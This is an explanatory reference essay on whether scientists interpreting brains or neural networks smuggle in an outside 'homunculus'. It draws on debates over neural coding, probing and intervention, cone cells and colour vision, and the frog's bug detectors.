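# Can an outside observer explain a brain or neural network without acting as its homunculus?

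## Homunculus explanations and the outside observer

A neuroscientist records from one neuron in a rat's brain while the rat walks around a box. The neuron fires rapidly when the rat is in the north corner and rarely elsewhere. The scientist reads the firing as "the rat is in the north corner" and then writes that the rat's brain knows where the rat is.

The reading is sound to the extent that anyone with the recording could make a good guess at the rat's location. The problem is inferring from this what the brain knows. The scientist can compare the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) with a view of the box from above, which the rest of the rat's brain doesn't have. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World*, changes in firing have meaning only for the scientist, who watches both the brain and the world, and no part of the brain has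 "the omniscience of the experimenter".

Researchers routinely use their own terms, such as places in the laboratory, colours or kinds of object, to describe the internal states of brains and artificial neural networks. Some of these descriptions explain how the system works, but others only seem to, because the reader silently does part of the system's job. Philosophers have a much older version of this worry, about a little man inside the head.

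### The little man and the regress

"Homunculus" is Latin for "little man". *Homunculus Fallacy*, a short entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines the fallacy as trying to explain agency, consciousness or something similar by pointing to a module that already solves the problem. Its example is an account of vision in which the retina records an image, the optic nerve carries it, and the visual cortex passes it on to the rest of the brain, which "sees" it. The earlier steps are physiology, but the last step assumes the seeing that the account was supposed to explain. Using the same account to explain how the rest of the brain sees would require another, smaller viewer inside it.

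Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, describes what a homunculus, or little man in the brain, would need. He needs legs, or something like them, to get around the brain, eyes to watch the spikes, and a memory to compare today's spikes with yesterday's. He also needs a brain to coordinate all this, and by the same reasoning that brain needs its own little man. The series never ends, and no stage of it explains what seeing consists of. A homunculus explanation, then, explains a capacity by relying on an interpreter, inside or outside the system, who already has that capacity.

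Hardly anyone believes there is a little man in the head, but ordinary phrasing can still imply one. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of exactly the same grey look different because one seems to lie in shadow. A common explanation is that the brain corrects the picture for the shadow, which implies that someone inside looks at the corrected picture. In his 2021 LessWrong post "The Homunculus Problem", Abram Demski says he thinks the fallacy is easier to spot than to avoid. Almost any talk of experience separates the experience from someone who has it, and theories that avoid this separation tend to leave out the experience. For example, a person can know that the squares match and still see them as different, but a model with a single probability for "same shade" cannot represent both. Demski's "homunculus problem" is to find a way of talking that avoids both failures. Explaining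 a capacity, such as finding the way to food, is a smaller task, though the explanation can still assume a homunculus.

### Simpler and simpler little men

Nizami quotes at length the philosopher Daniel Dennett's well-known reply to the regress, from *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett described how a programmer in artificial intelligence makes a machine understand something. The programmer splits the task into smaller ones and imagines a clerk in charge of each, then splits the clerks' tasks in turn. Every clerk is less clever than the committee it belongs to. At the bottom, the clerks only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can do their work. Dennett called this "discharging" the homunculi. The psychologist Fred Attneave had made a similar argument in 1961, when he wrote that the regress is a problem only for those who want the homunculus to do everything.

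Philosophers call the resulting programme homuncular functionalism. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor finds three rules in it. A part must do a different job from the whole, the part's job must be simpler, and the analysis must continue until no part's job requires intelligence.

Nizami thinks the reply fails, for several reasons. One is that a homunculus by definition has the full capacity of its host, so Dennett has changed the meaning of the word without removing the homunculus. Another is that neurons do not sit inside other neurons the way offices sit inside departments. Neither objection weakens Dennett's position much, because he wanted to get rid of the fully capable homunculus, and an organisation chart can describe parts that lie side by side. Nizami's better argument is that a clerk who can only answer yes or no is still making a decision, and making decisions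 is what whole people do. Nizami found the same complaint in a 1980 critique by Joseph Margolis, who held that nobody knows how to reduce purposive states to purposeless ones, however small the pieces.

Figdor objects from the opposite side, arguing that a part may have the same capacity it helps to explain. Planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate (an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober), and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Such explanations are incomplete until someone explains how nuclei rotate, but nobody calls them circular. Scientists can speak of rotation at any scale because the equations of angular momentum define it, whatever the rotating object is made of. Figdor thinks psychology is acquiring such equations. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It treats a choice between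 two options as a build-up of evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and it captures how people trade speed against accuracy. Psychologists developed the model using human data. Other researchers later applied it to fruit flies, and they had to test whether it fitted them. If it also fitted some group of neurons, Figdor would see no reason in principle to deny that those neurons decide.

Figdor seems right that repetition is not what is wrong with homunculus explanations. A rat's brain might well contain a circuit that works out the rat's position, and naming that circuit would be progress, though we would still need to explain how the circuit does it. A homunculus explanation never provides that further explanation, because it relies entirely on the unexplained capacity. Sober, whom Nizami also cites, noted that a clever homunculus may explain why someone now sees the page in front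 of them without explaining what seeing is.

### The interpreter outside the head

The simplest homunculus in Dennett's account picks the larger of two numbers. If a chip does that job, it contains voltages, and an engineer decided which voltage counts as which number. The philosopher John Searle concluded that without a homunculus there is no computation, "just an electronic circuit". Nizami, who quotes him, argues that neuroscientists act as the homunculus when they work back from spikes to stimuli. On this view, a theorist could eliminate every homunculus inside the head and still need someone outside it to interpret the recordings.

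That person is the external homunculus: the scientist, when an explanation works only because the scientist interprets the system's states.

Searle's point does not make every explanation of this kind suspect. A circuit that compares two voltages will switch one way or the other whether or not anyone thinks of the voltages as numbers or calls one of them "larger". This also somewhat weakens Nizami's complaint about yes-or-no clerks, because the circuit switches without anyone's help, even if "decide" may be too grand a word for what it does.

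An observer's concept is a category or variable that a scientist uses to describe a system, whether or not the system responds to it. Scientists can use such a concept in two different ways. One is as vocabulary for a physical condition, as when a meteorologist explains a bank of cloud by low pressure. The explanation does not require the cloud to have a concept of pressure, because the air rises and cools and the water condenses whether or not anyone measures the pressure.

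The sentence "the neuron signals the north corner, so the rat knows where it is and sets off for the food" uses knowledge of what the firing stands for to explain what happens between the firing and the rat's setting off. So far, only the scientist has that knowledge, so the explanation depends on the observer's concept and fails without the observer.

The scientist's own contribution to an explanation is easy to miss. Brette, in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, points out that when neuroscientists say that neurons encode some feature of an experiment, the code depends on experimental details that the spike count does not carry. Only someone who already knows which box the rat is in and how the recording sessions went can infer "north corner" from a burst of spikes. Figdor similarly says that an artificial network's inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, and that nothing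 in the network itself determines whether those numbers relate to a psychological process at all.

It is hard to say whether researchers keep the two uses apart. Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, discusses a survey by the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, which drew about 800 answers from neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and others. The survey described experiments in which, for instance, part of the brain becomes active when a person sees a face. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how confidently they would say that the activity was about the face, conveyed information about it, or represented it. Many chose the middle of the scale, and respondents were very reluctant to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. Favela and Machery took this as evidence of confusion between natural signs, such as smoke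 from a fire, and representations, such as a map of a city, which can be wrong in a way that natural signs cannot. Middling answers to short written scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the philosopher Rosa Cao objected that the survey may have missed ways that scientists use the word "representation" confidently. She doesn't object to loose usage itself, but thinks the harm comes from sliding between the two senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't".

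### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which Cao co-wrote, separates these senses into states that merely carry information, states the system could use, and states it does use. Each sense has its own typical experiment, and each experiment leaves a different amount to the observer.

An internal state *r* carries information about some feature of the world *x* if *r* depends statistically on *x*, meaning that *p*(*r* | *x*) differs from *p*(*r*) for at least some values of *x*. In neuroscience the usual evidence is a tuning curve, a plot of a neuron's response against one quantity that the experimenter varies, such as the scientist's graph of the rat neuron's firing against the rat's position. This standard is very permissive. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and causes and effects carry equal information about each other.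 The standard also leaves no room for error. If a patch of brain responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, its activity carries information about "face or socket", and the statistics give no basis for calling its response to the sockets a mistake.

A state is usable only if its information bears on the system's goals, is in a format that some later stage could extract, or both. The signals leaving the eye already carry information about which object is in view, but no simple rule can get "cat" from that information until later visual areas change its format. Processing cannot add information to a signal, but it can make more of the information usable by something else, which gives Baker and colleagues a way to explain what the intermediate stages are for.

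Here the standard tool is a decoder, which researchers on artificial networks usually call a probe. It is a statistical model that the scientist trains on labelled examples to predict a label from internal activity. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies the activity of each neuron by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "north corner" when

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ > *b*.

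Training finds the weights *w* and threshold *b* that classify as many of the labelled examples correctly as possible. The scientist chooses the labels. The scientist also chooses a linear decoder, usually assuming that a later brain area or network layer could do something equally simple. Baker and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on these choices. They add that a state may have no effect on anything in the system even if a decoder can extract a label from it perfectly.

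Evidence that a system uses an internal state comes mostly from intervention, which means changing the state directly and observing what changes downstream. In one classic experiment, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many of its neurons carry information about the direction of individual dots. When experimenters alter activity in the visual area called MT, the monkey's judgements change. If altering a part of the nervous system does not affect the judgements, that part does not represent the direction of motion in this third sense, even if a decoder can read the direction from it accurately. Baker and colleagues apply the same test to large language models. They count an internal state that correlates with a concept as used only if changing it alters the output in a predictable way.

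Baker and colleagues say that none of the three senses, including the last, is the correct notion of representation, because each serves a different kind of research. Someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone can do almost nothing with it, so a strict test of use would exclude the memory, even though it may matter a great deal once the person begins to learn the language. Interventions are also imprecise and often affect whole regions of the brain at once. Even a successful intervention can leave open a state's content, which is whatever someone takes the state to be about. Scientists have long known which part of a frog's brain drives its strike at prey, but they still argue over whether the activity there means "food" or "small moving thing".

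At a conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster to mark which of the three senses they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which they relied on in print. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal and sampled only whoever came by, so it is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if researchers often believe a representation is used before they have evidence that it is.

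Use matters more than the other two for the homunculus question, because a state does nothing until something acts on it. Baker and colleagues directly address the worry that a user would be a homunculus. By a user they mean only the process or entity that a state feeds into and that performs the task in question, such as a later brain area or the whole animal. A plainer word is "reader", meaning whatever takes an internal state as input and acts on it. A network layer that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights is a reader, and it doesn't need to understand what the inputs stand for.

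A scientist can also be a reader of a neural state, and in some cases that changes the state's content. For example, an engineer could use a person's EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, as a password. The pattern would then identify the person to a computer, whatever its role in the brain. Baker and colleagues think most neuroscience is different, because a neuroscientist generally wants to know what the animal does with the state, and so often keeps to decoders that a brain could plausibly implement. That is a fair account of the aim, but a given study may not achieve it, and a decoder's being simple enough for a brain does not show that a brain uses it.

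### Three questions for each case

This reference applies the same three questions to eight cases, five from perception and neuroscience and three from artificial networks. The questions were written for this reference, and none of the authors above proposed them as a test.

One way to check a causal account for a hidden homunculus is to replace the label with a neutral symbol, so that "the neuron signals the north corner" becomes "state K occurs". If the account works, we can still follow the steps from K to the cells it excites, to the cells those excite, and to the rat turning left. If it relied on an external homunculus, we can't get past K, because the next step depended on somebody knowing what K meant. K alone doesn't explain why turning left gets the rat fed. That explanation has to mention where the food is, but it can do so as a fact about the box, without anyone inside the rat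 having to read the location off K.

*Does the system's own distinction match the scientist's label outside the test set?* A system's own distinction is a difference between internal states that other parts of the system respond to differently. It may match the scientist's label on every example in an experiment but differ from it on the next one. For example, a decoder tested only on faces and cars can score perfectly using activity that varies with roundness, and showing the system a football would reveal the mismatch. One safeguard is label-free analysis, in which the scientist looks for structure in the internal activity without using any description of the stimuli or behaviour, and only then checks whether the labels match that structure.

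*Does anything in the system respond to the difference?* The answer is yes only if some part of the system behaves differently because of the difference, and showing this usually requires an intervention.

An old-fashioned thermostat shows how the answers can differ. It contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and eventually closes a switch that turns on the heating. The householder labels the bent strip "the room is too cold". The explanation still works if a neutral symbol replaces that label, since the bent strip closes the switch whatever it is called. Something also responds to the difference, namely the heating. But the strip bends with its own temperature, so if someone holds a cup of hot tea under it, the heating goes off even in a freezing room. "The room is too cold" is therefore the householder's concept, which is close to the strip's own distinction in ordinary conditions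 but wrong when the tea warms the strip. The heating works without anybody there to interpret the strip. The case for the rat's neuron is weaker as long as the recording is the only evidence. The account stops at the firing, the neuron has been tested in only one box, and nobody has yet looked for anything that responds to the firing.

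## Colour and the single cone cell

Colour vision depends on cones, which are light-sensitive cells in the eye. A cone is an easier case than the rat's neuron because simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish what an experimenter can learn from it and what the animal can.

The example goes back to Francis Crick's 1979 article "Thinking about the Brain", which described the "fallacy of the overwise neuron", the mistake of thinking that a single cell's signal carries more information than it can. Brette uses the cone to show how easily the mistake happens. An experimenter shines lights of different wavelengths on a cone and measures the electric current it produces. The current varies with the wavelength, so the experimenter can work out the wavelength from the current and might conclude that the cone encodes wavelength, yet an animal with only one type of cone is colour blind.

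Most people have experienced something similar in very dim light, when human vision relies on the rods. Rods are all of one type, so a red coat and a green one both look grey.

### Two lights with the same response

A cone contains a pigment that absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. To a first approximation, its response is the intensity of the light multiplied by the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength:

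*r* = *I* × *s*(*λ*).

Real cones adapt and saturate, and the sensitivities used here are invented to keep the sums easy. Suppose that cone A has a sensitivity of 0.5 at 500 nanometres, a bluish green, and 1.0 at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. With the lamp fixed at intensity 1, a response of 0.5 means 500 nanometres and a response of 1.0 means 550. (The experimenter also has to know that the light is on the short side of the cone's peak, since sensitivity falls again at longer wavelengths and some light there would give 0.5 too.)

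When intensity also varies, different wavelengths can produce the same response. Light of 500 nanometres at intensity 2 gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and light of 550 nanometres at intensity 1 gives 1 × 1.0 = 1.0. The next cell in the retina therefore receives the same input from both lights, and no analysis of the cone's current could tell them apart. Information about wavelength is lost in the pigment, because wavelength affects how likely the pigment is to absorb a photon but not what the photon does once absorbed.

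The experimenter can still tell the lights apart by dividing the response by the intensity and looking up the resulting sensitivity on a graph. Only the response comes from the cone. The intensity comes from the lamp setting, and the graph from earlier recordings.

### A second cone, and a mixture

Give the animal a second type of cone, B, with a sensitivity of 0.8 at 500 nanometres and 0.4 at 550. For a light of a single wavelength, the intensity cancels when we divide one response by the other:

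*r*ₐ / *r*ᵦ = (*I* × *s*ₐ) / (*I* × *s*ᵦ) = *s*ₐ / *s*ᵦ.

The ratio of the two cones' responses is 0.625 at 500 nanometres and 2.5 at 550, however bright the light. Comparing the responses therefore distinguishes the two wavelengths, which previously required the experimenter's knowledge of the lamp.

The pair of cones doesn't encode wavelength either, because a mixture with no single wavelength can produce the same two responses as a pure light. If both lights shine on the same spot, their effects add, so cone A responds with 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and cone B with 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, a ratio of 1. If both cones have a sensitivity of 0.8 at 520 nanometres (also invented), a pure 520-nanometre light at intensity 2.5 also produces a response of 2.0 in each cone.

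| Light | Cone A | Cone B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm, intensity 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| 550 nm, intensity 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Both of these together | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 520 nm, intensity 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An experimenter who had tested only pure lights would read the mixture as "520 nanometres", although it contains no light of that wavelength. The animal does not seem to be at fault. Its cones respond to the balance between two overlapping ranges of wavelength, and the experimenter called that balance "wavelength" because every light in the experiment had only one.

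Human colour vision works in much the same way with three types of cone. InformIT's *The Visual System and the Brain* explains that adjusting the relative activation of the three types can produce most of the colour sensations people have. A mixture of red and green light can look yellow with no yellow wavelength in it, which is how a television shows a lemon. A single type of cone doesn't have a colour of its own either. Physics Today's *Photoreceptors, carburetors, and intelligent design* (2010) warns against assuming that we see blue whenever the "blue" cones fire. It discusses a study by E. J. Chichilnisky and his collaborators, who were working out how cells in the primate retina connect to the cones, which can't be inferred from the cones' names.

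### What the experimenter adds

Brette thinks the same thing happens, less visibly, whenever someone claims to have found a neural code. A neuron's response depends on the quantity the experimenter varies, *x*, and on many other conditions, *c*, so that *r* = *f*(*x*, *c*). For the cone, *x* is wavelength and *c* includes intensity. The experimenter holds *c* at some value *c*₀ and plots *f*(*x*, *c*₀), which is the tuning curve. To use the curve to infer the stimulus from the response, an observer has to know that the conditions were *c*₀ and that *x* was the quantity that varied. The number *r* includes neither fact. In Brette's terms, a variable's value does not contain what defines the variable. For example, "37" on a slip of paper might be a patient's temperature or a house number.

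The heart's spiking cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so a physiologist could plot a tuning curve for running speed and use it to estimate the speed from the firing. Hardly anyone would conclude that the heart encodes running speed. Schultz and Gava, commenting on Brette's original article, said that this example wouldn't be a "reasonable coding analysis" because it picks the wrong variables. In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, Brette (2019) answered that the dispute was about what makes a coding analysis reasonable. Another commentator, Gomez-Marin, called this kind of confusion a "clash of Umwelts", an *Umwelt* being the world as it matters to a particular creature.

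One objection is that the missing context might be elsewhere in the brain. Cone B supplied what cone A lacked, and a brain has many neurons to compare. Something like this may happen in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes, where neurons change their tuning according to the animal's task. That would make their signals ambiguous to any cell that lacked information about the task. In a review that Brette quotes, Gilbert and Li propose that "higher-order" areas set the task and so can interpret the returning signal. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send conflicting instructions, and what coordinates the higher areas themselves. These are fair questions for physiologists, but they don't show that the proposal is wrong.

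Lehky and Sereno took the objection further, suggesting that neuroscientists look at the responses of whole populations of neurons and the relations between them. Brette replied that the responses "do not represent the relation, they only instantiate it", and that it is the observer who notices the relation. He is right that the relation can exist without being represented. Responses of 1.0 and 1.6 have a ratio of 0.625 whether or not anything in the eye compares them. But a cell in the retina could also make the comparison. If one type of cone excites the cell and another type inhibits it, as happens with many retinal cells, its output depends on how the two responses compare. The cell doesn't have to interpret the responses as information about wavelengths to do this.

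### Encodings and their interpreters

The psychologist Mark Bickhard has a more general objection to what he calls "encodingism", the view that mental representations are encodings. Mirski and Bickhard (2019), in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, say that this view damages any model of cognition that adopts it, inside or outside neuroscience. Their central claim, which Brette quotes, is that "encodings always require an interpreter", and that this interpreter must already understand both things the code connects and the connection itself.

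In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for S. To use the code, an operator has to recognise the dots, know the letter S, and know that the dots stand for it. The code makes it easier to send messages between people who already have an alphabet, but it can't explain how anyone came to have one.

If we explain how an animal knows about wavelengths by saying that its cones encode them, we need an interpreter that can represent the cone's current, the wavelength and the link between them. If that interpreter is a later group of neurons whose firing also encodes wavelength, their firing needs an interpreter too, and the homunculus regress starts again.

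"Always" seems too strong, though. Merker, another commentator, objected to the loose use of "code" and offered the genetic code as a proper one. Triplets of nucleotides, the chemical letters of a gene, correspond to amino acids, and a different assignment would have worked as well. A cell uses this code to build proteins, although nothing in the cell knows what a nucleotide or an amino acid is. So an encoding can have a reader that knows nothing about the symbols or what they stand for. But the genetic code doesn't explain anyone's knowledge of amino acids. I think the regress is a problem for an encoding that is supposed to account for knowledge, such as knowledge of wavelengths, but not for one that only accounts for the way one cell drives another.

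Brette also thinks that "decode" is misleading when neuroscientists apply it to a brain. An experimenter who decodes a cone's current gets a wavelength in nanometres, the kind of thing the experiment began with. Neurons turn activity into other activity, and eventually into movement, without ever needing to produce a figure in nanometres. He gives the stretch reflex as an example. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. A physiologist can explain why the muscle settles at a stable length by studying the loop formed by the two neurons and the muscle, without looking for a code for "stretch" or a neuron that subtracts one length from another.

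Reeke (2019), in *Not just a bad metaphor*, criticises codes for a different reason. He says that they imply algorithms, which compute their outputs without reference to what the signals mean, whereas the brain operates on meaningful signals. This may be true, but it doesn't explain what makes a signal meaningful to the cells that receive it. Brette and Bickhard would both start with action and what an organism can anticipate about the results.

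### The case for coding

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend coding as a way of explaining a system by taking it apart. They disagree with Brette about both representation and causation, but they answer him only on causation.

He claimed that an organism has functions but its components don't. Barack and Jaegle reply that biologists give functions to parts all the time, such as circulating the blood to the heart. A part can have a function in the modest sense that it contributes to something the whole system does, whether or not the part has goals. On this view, a cone's function can be to turn light into a current that other cells can use.

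They also argue that psychology needs this kind of analysis, which is the method of Dennett's committee of clerks. They think coding suits it well because encoding and decoding are defined in purely probabilistic terms. They acknowledge that researchers still have to determine the contents of the messages.

That last admission matters for the cone because the probabilities depend on the experiment. Suppose that lights of 500 and 550 nanometres are equally likely and the intensity is always 1. Cone A's response then settles which light it was, which is one bit of information, the amount needed to answer one yes-or-no question. Now let the intensity be 1 or 2, again with equal chances. The response is 0.5 or 1.0 at 500 nanometres, and 1.0 or 2.0 at 550. Half the time it is 1.0, which doesn't distinguish the wavelengths, so on average the response carries half a bit. The cone is the same in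 both experiments. Probabilities can describe what it does without a homunculus, but somebody still has to say which lights the animal meets outside the laboratory.

The other dispute is about causal structure. Brette says that coding implies a linear sequence from input to encoder to decoder to output, whereas the parts of a brain all act on one another at once, like the parts of a tent. Barack and Jaegle call this argument a category mistake, because a concept with a linear structure can apply to a system without one. They add that repeated linear steps can approximate circular systems very well, and point to artificial networks that work in discrete steps but model handwriting, speech and robot control.

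Brette answers with a picture of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three lock, and someone who studied the gears only in pairs would never find out why. The example is good, but it doesn't fully answer the point about approximation, because a step-by-step simulation that included all three contacts would also lock. It does show that a simulation built from simple steps has to include the whole arrangement, and that a list of what each part does to its neighbour isn't yet an explanation.

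He makes a similar point about interventions, using a car park with ten spaces and twelve employees. People who arrive early find a space, and so does a latecomer who starts arriving early. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier. Both the correlation and the intervention are sound, but two people will still have nowhere to park. Similarly, in neuroscience, changing one cell's activity can show that something responds to it without showing how the system works.

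### Colour as a communication problem

Gallistel's reply to Brette is more relevant to the cone, because it describes perception as "world-brain communication" and uses colour vision as the example. Surfaces differ in their reflectance, the proportion of light they reflect at each wavelength. Gallistel claims that the brain's encoding of colour captures much of the information available in the reflectances of natural surfaces. Reflectance is a better candidate than wavelength for what colour vision is about. A ripe fruit reflects a broad mixture of wavelengths, so knowing a single wavelength would be of little use to an animal that wants to eat it.

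Brette concedes part of this. To sense light, an organism has to convert it into a biological signal such as a flow of ions, and he accepts that this conversion, called transduction, can be treated as a communication problem. It then makes sense to ask how noisy the signal is and how much of it is redundant. He accepts the same for the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which everything the eye sends to the brain must pass. Horace Barlow had this sort of problem in mind in 1961, when he proposed that sensory systems code their inputs efficiently.

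Brette qualifies his concession by pointing out that species living in the same surroundings can have colour vision with different numbers of dimensions, depending, for example, on whether they have two types of cone or three. The statistics of natural scenes alone can't explain that difference, so an explanation must also consider what matters to each animal. He also objects that Gallistel's evidence about colour comes from behaviour, which can show that an animal acts as if it had computed some quantity, but not whether any neurons encode that quantity.

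Many sensory neurons, including some in the eye, adapt by responding less and less to a stimulus that stays the same. Researchers sometimes explain this as a way of transmitting more information. Brette points out that the extra information is available only to a receiver that can take account of how the code has changed. An ideal observer, an imaginary statistician who knows all the relevant probabilities, could do this, but a later cell in the retina might not be able to. To show that the animal benefits, a researcher would have to find something downstream that compensates for the change.

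Brette and Gallistel disagree much more about cognition than about cones. Light reaches the eye as a physical signal, so it is reasonable to ask how much of that signal gets through. Brette doubts that a category such as "tree" exists in the world in the same way, for the senses to transmit, and suspects that the mind constructs it.

### The cone without its label

Suppose we replace "the cone signals 550 nanometres" with "the cone is in state K", where K is a response of 1.0. The physiology of the cone is unaffected. Light reaches the pigment, K occurs, and the next cell changes its activity. But K alone cannot explain how an animal with only cone A picks a 550-nanometre berry from among 500-nanometre leaves, because K occurs for both when the leaves are twice as bright as the berry. Explaining the choice by the cone's response works only while the experimenter keeps track of the brightness.

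A single cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so the label "wavelength" fails outside the test set when the lamp is made brighter. With two types of cone, the label still works when the brightness changes. It fails for a mixture of wavelengths, because a mixture has no single wavelength even though the ratio of the cones' responses is still well defined.

Later cells respond to a cone's current, so an animal with one type of cone can still tell a bright light from a dim one. In people, something also responds to the balance between cone types, since changing that balance changes the colour they see. But a brain can respond to wavelength without the person seeing colour. In The New York Review of Books, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Mr. I., a painter who had lost all his colour vision after a car accident. When the neurophysiologist Semir Zeki tested him with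 lights of different wavelengths, Mr. I. could tell them apart very well. His cones still worked and his brain still responded to differences in wavelength, but he saw the world in black, white and grey.

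## The frog's bug detector

A frog's retina processes visual signals heavily before they reach the optic nerve. About a million light receptors supply half a million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the nerve, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors. Physiologists had studied these cells by switching small spots of light on and off. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus. If the cells detect patterns, results obtained with spots could be correct but misleading.

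The team, which included Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, planned to show frogs as many kinds of things as they could, including prey, things a frog would flee from and geometrical figures. The frog lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere. The experimenters attached small objects to magnets and moved them around the inner surface with a larger magnet outside, while an electrode recorded from fibres in the optic nerve or from their endings in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain.

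They found four main kinds of fibre. One fires when a sharp edge enters its patch of the visual field, and keeps firing while the edge stays there. Another fires only at moving edges, and a third at dimming over a wide area. The team thought the fourth kind, the "net convexity detectors", was the most remarkable. These fibres fire when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees wide, moves into their patch, and can go on firing if the object stops there. A finger at arm's length covers one or two degrees. Neither a change in the general lighting nor a long straight edge sets them off. A fibre with a patch 7 degrees wide did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees across when the square entered edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first.

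In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and his colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. Later writers usually call them bug detectors.

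### Whose concept is "bug"?

The recordings that illustrate the paper used plain black discs, squares and strips, not bugs. Frogs are not much more discriminating than the fibres. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat, and will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

The team's rule was to name each fibre after the quality that excited it most. The rule is sensible, but the names come from the people applying it. "Convexity" and "bug" both describe the stimuli that worked best, but a frog presumably has no use for the concept of convexity.

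To explain why they used lifelike stimuli, the team compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them to a weather station in code. Anyone who can see the same part of the sky can soon work out the code, but flashing lights at the man would not help. This is a good argument for using lifelike stimuli. But a tectal cell receives the eye's signals without any separate view of the scene or knowledge of what a bug is. The comparison therefore explains how a physiologist could discover what the firing goes with, but not how the firing helps the frog.

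The four kinds of fibre end in four layers of the tectum. Each layer is a map of the retina, and the maps line up, so a tectal cell with a branch running through all four layers can receive every kind of signal about the same part of the scene. About three months after the team cut an optic nerve, its fibres had grown back to the right regions and layers. A tectal cell could plausibly use these signals without any knowledge of bugs. But the frogs were lying still under a cloth, so the recordings could not show how such a cell's response would affect a frog's behaviour.

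### A toad and a piece of cardboard

In *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, Ewert (1974) started from the animal's behaviour instead. He put a toad in a glass cylinder and moved a piece of black cardboard around it, seven centimetres away, against a white background. A toad that treats the cardboard as prey keeps turning to face it, so he counted the turns per minute while varying the cardboard's size and shape. He also recorded from ganglion cells in the retina while similar objects crossed the part of the scene that each cell responds to.

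| Change to the cardboard | Toad's turning | Firing of retinal ganglion cells |
|---|---|---|
| A larger square | Increases up to 4–8 degrees, then falls; above 30 degrees the toad turns away | Increases until the square fills the centre of the cell's patch, then falls |
| A small square stretched along its path | Increases, then levels off | Hardly changes |
| A small square stretched across its path | Falls | Almost the same as for a square of equal height |

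The toads responded strongly to a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, but lost interest when a similar strip moved broadside. The direction of movement matters only in relation to the strip's shape. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, a summary of his group's work, that a horizontal strip stops being wormlike if it moves vertically.

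The toad chased a square and ignored an upright bar of the same height, but none of its retinal cells fired much differently for the two. Ewert concluded that the retina contains no "worm-detectors" and that the toad must make the distinction later in the visual pathway. In the tectum he found cells that fire less the further an object extends across its direction of movement, much as the toad turns toward such objects less.

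Ewert prefers to call these cells "prey detectors". "Worm detectors" would repeat the problem with "bug", since beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move along the length of their bodies. He defines "prey" by what the toads pursued, which is an improvement because it ties the word to the animal's behavior. But what counts as prey changes even for one toad, depending on the season and the animal's motivation, and feeding toads by hand makes them less selective for wormlike shapes. The preference for these shapes was strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, so Ewert's results do not show how the frogs of 1959 would have responded to the same cardboard.

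### Fly, food or small dark thing

Suppose a frog snaps at a moving lead pellet. The frog made a mistake if the firing of its convexity detectors was about food or a fly, but not if it was about a small dark moving thing, since the pellet is one. Two physiologists could agree about every spike and still disagree about whether the frog made a mistake.

If someone simply chose a description, the content would depend on an outside interpreter, so philosophers have looked for facts about the frog that would determine the content without one. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes two approaches. The older one, found in the work of Fred Dretske, relies on physical correlation. The other, teleosemantics, relies on biological function and dates from the mid-1980s work of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect that natural selection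 favoured it for. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because the pumping helped animals with hearts survive.

Dretske began with indication. On his strict version, a state indicates a fly only if, in normal conditions, it guarantees that a fly is there. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, the detector's firing indicates flies and small dark moving things equally well. In a second pond, where a tenth of the small dark moving things are drifting seeds, the firing makes a fly only 90 per cent likely and so no longer indicates one, though nothing in the frog has changed.

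Dretske therefore added that a state represents only what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, since a thing can fail to perform its function, but it doesn't settle which description is correct in the first pond. The fibres of the frog's ancestors indicated both things, and selection could have favoured them for indicating either. Dretske thought learning might narrow the options in an animal that keeps acquiring new signs of the same thing. That doesn't help much with the frog's retina, because Lettvin and colleagues thought its operations were built in genetically.

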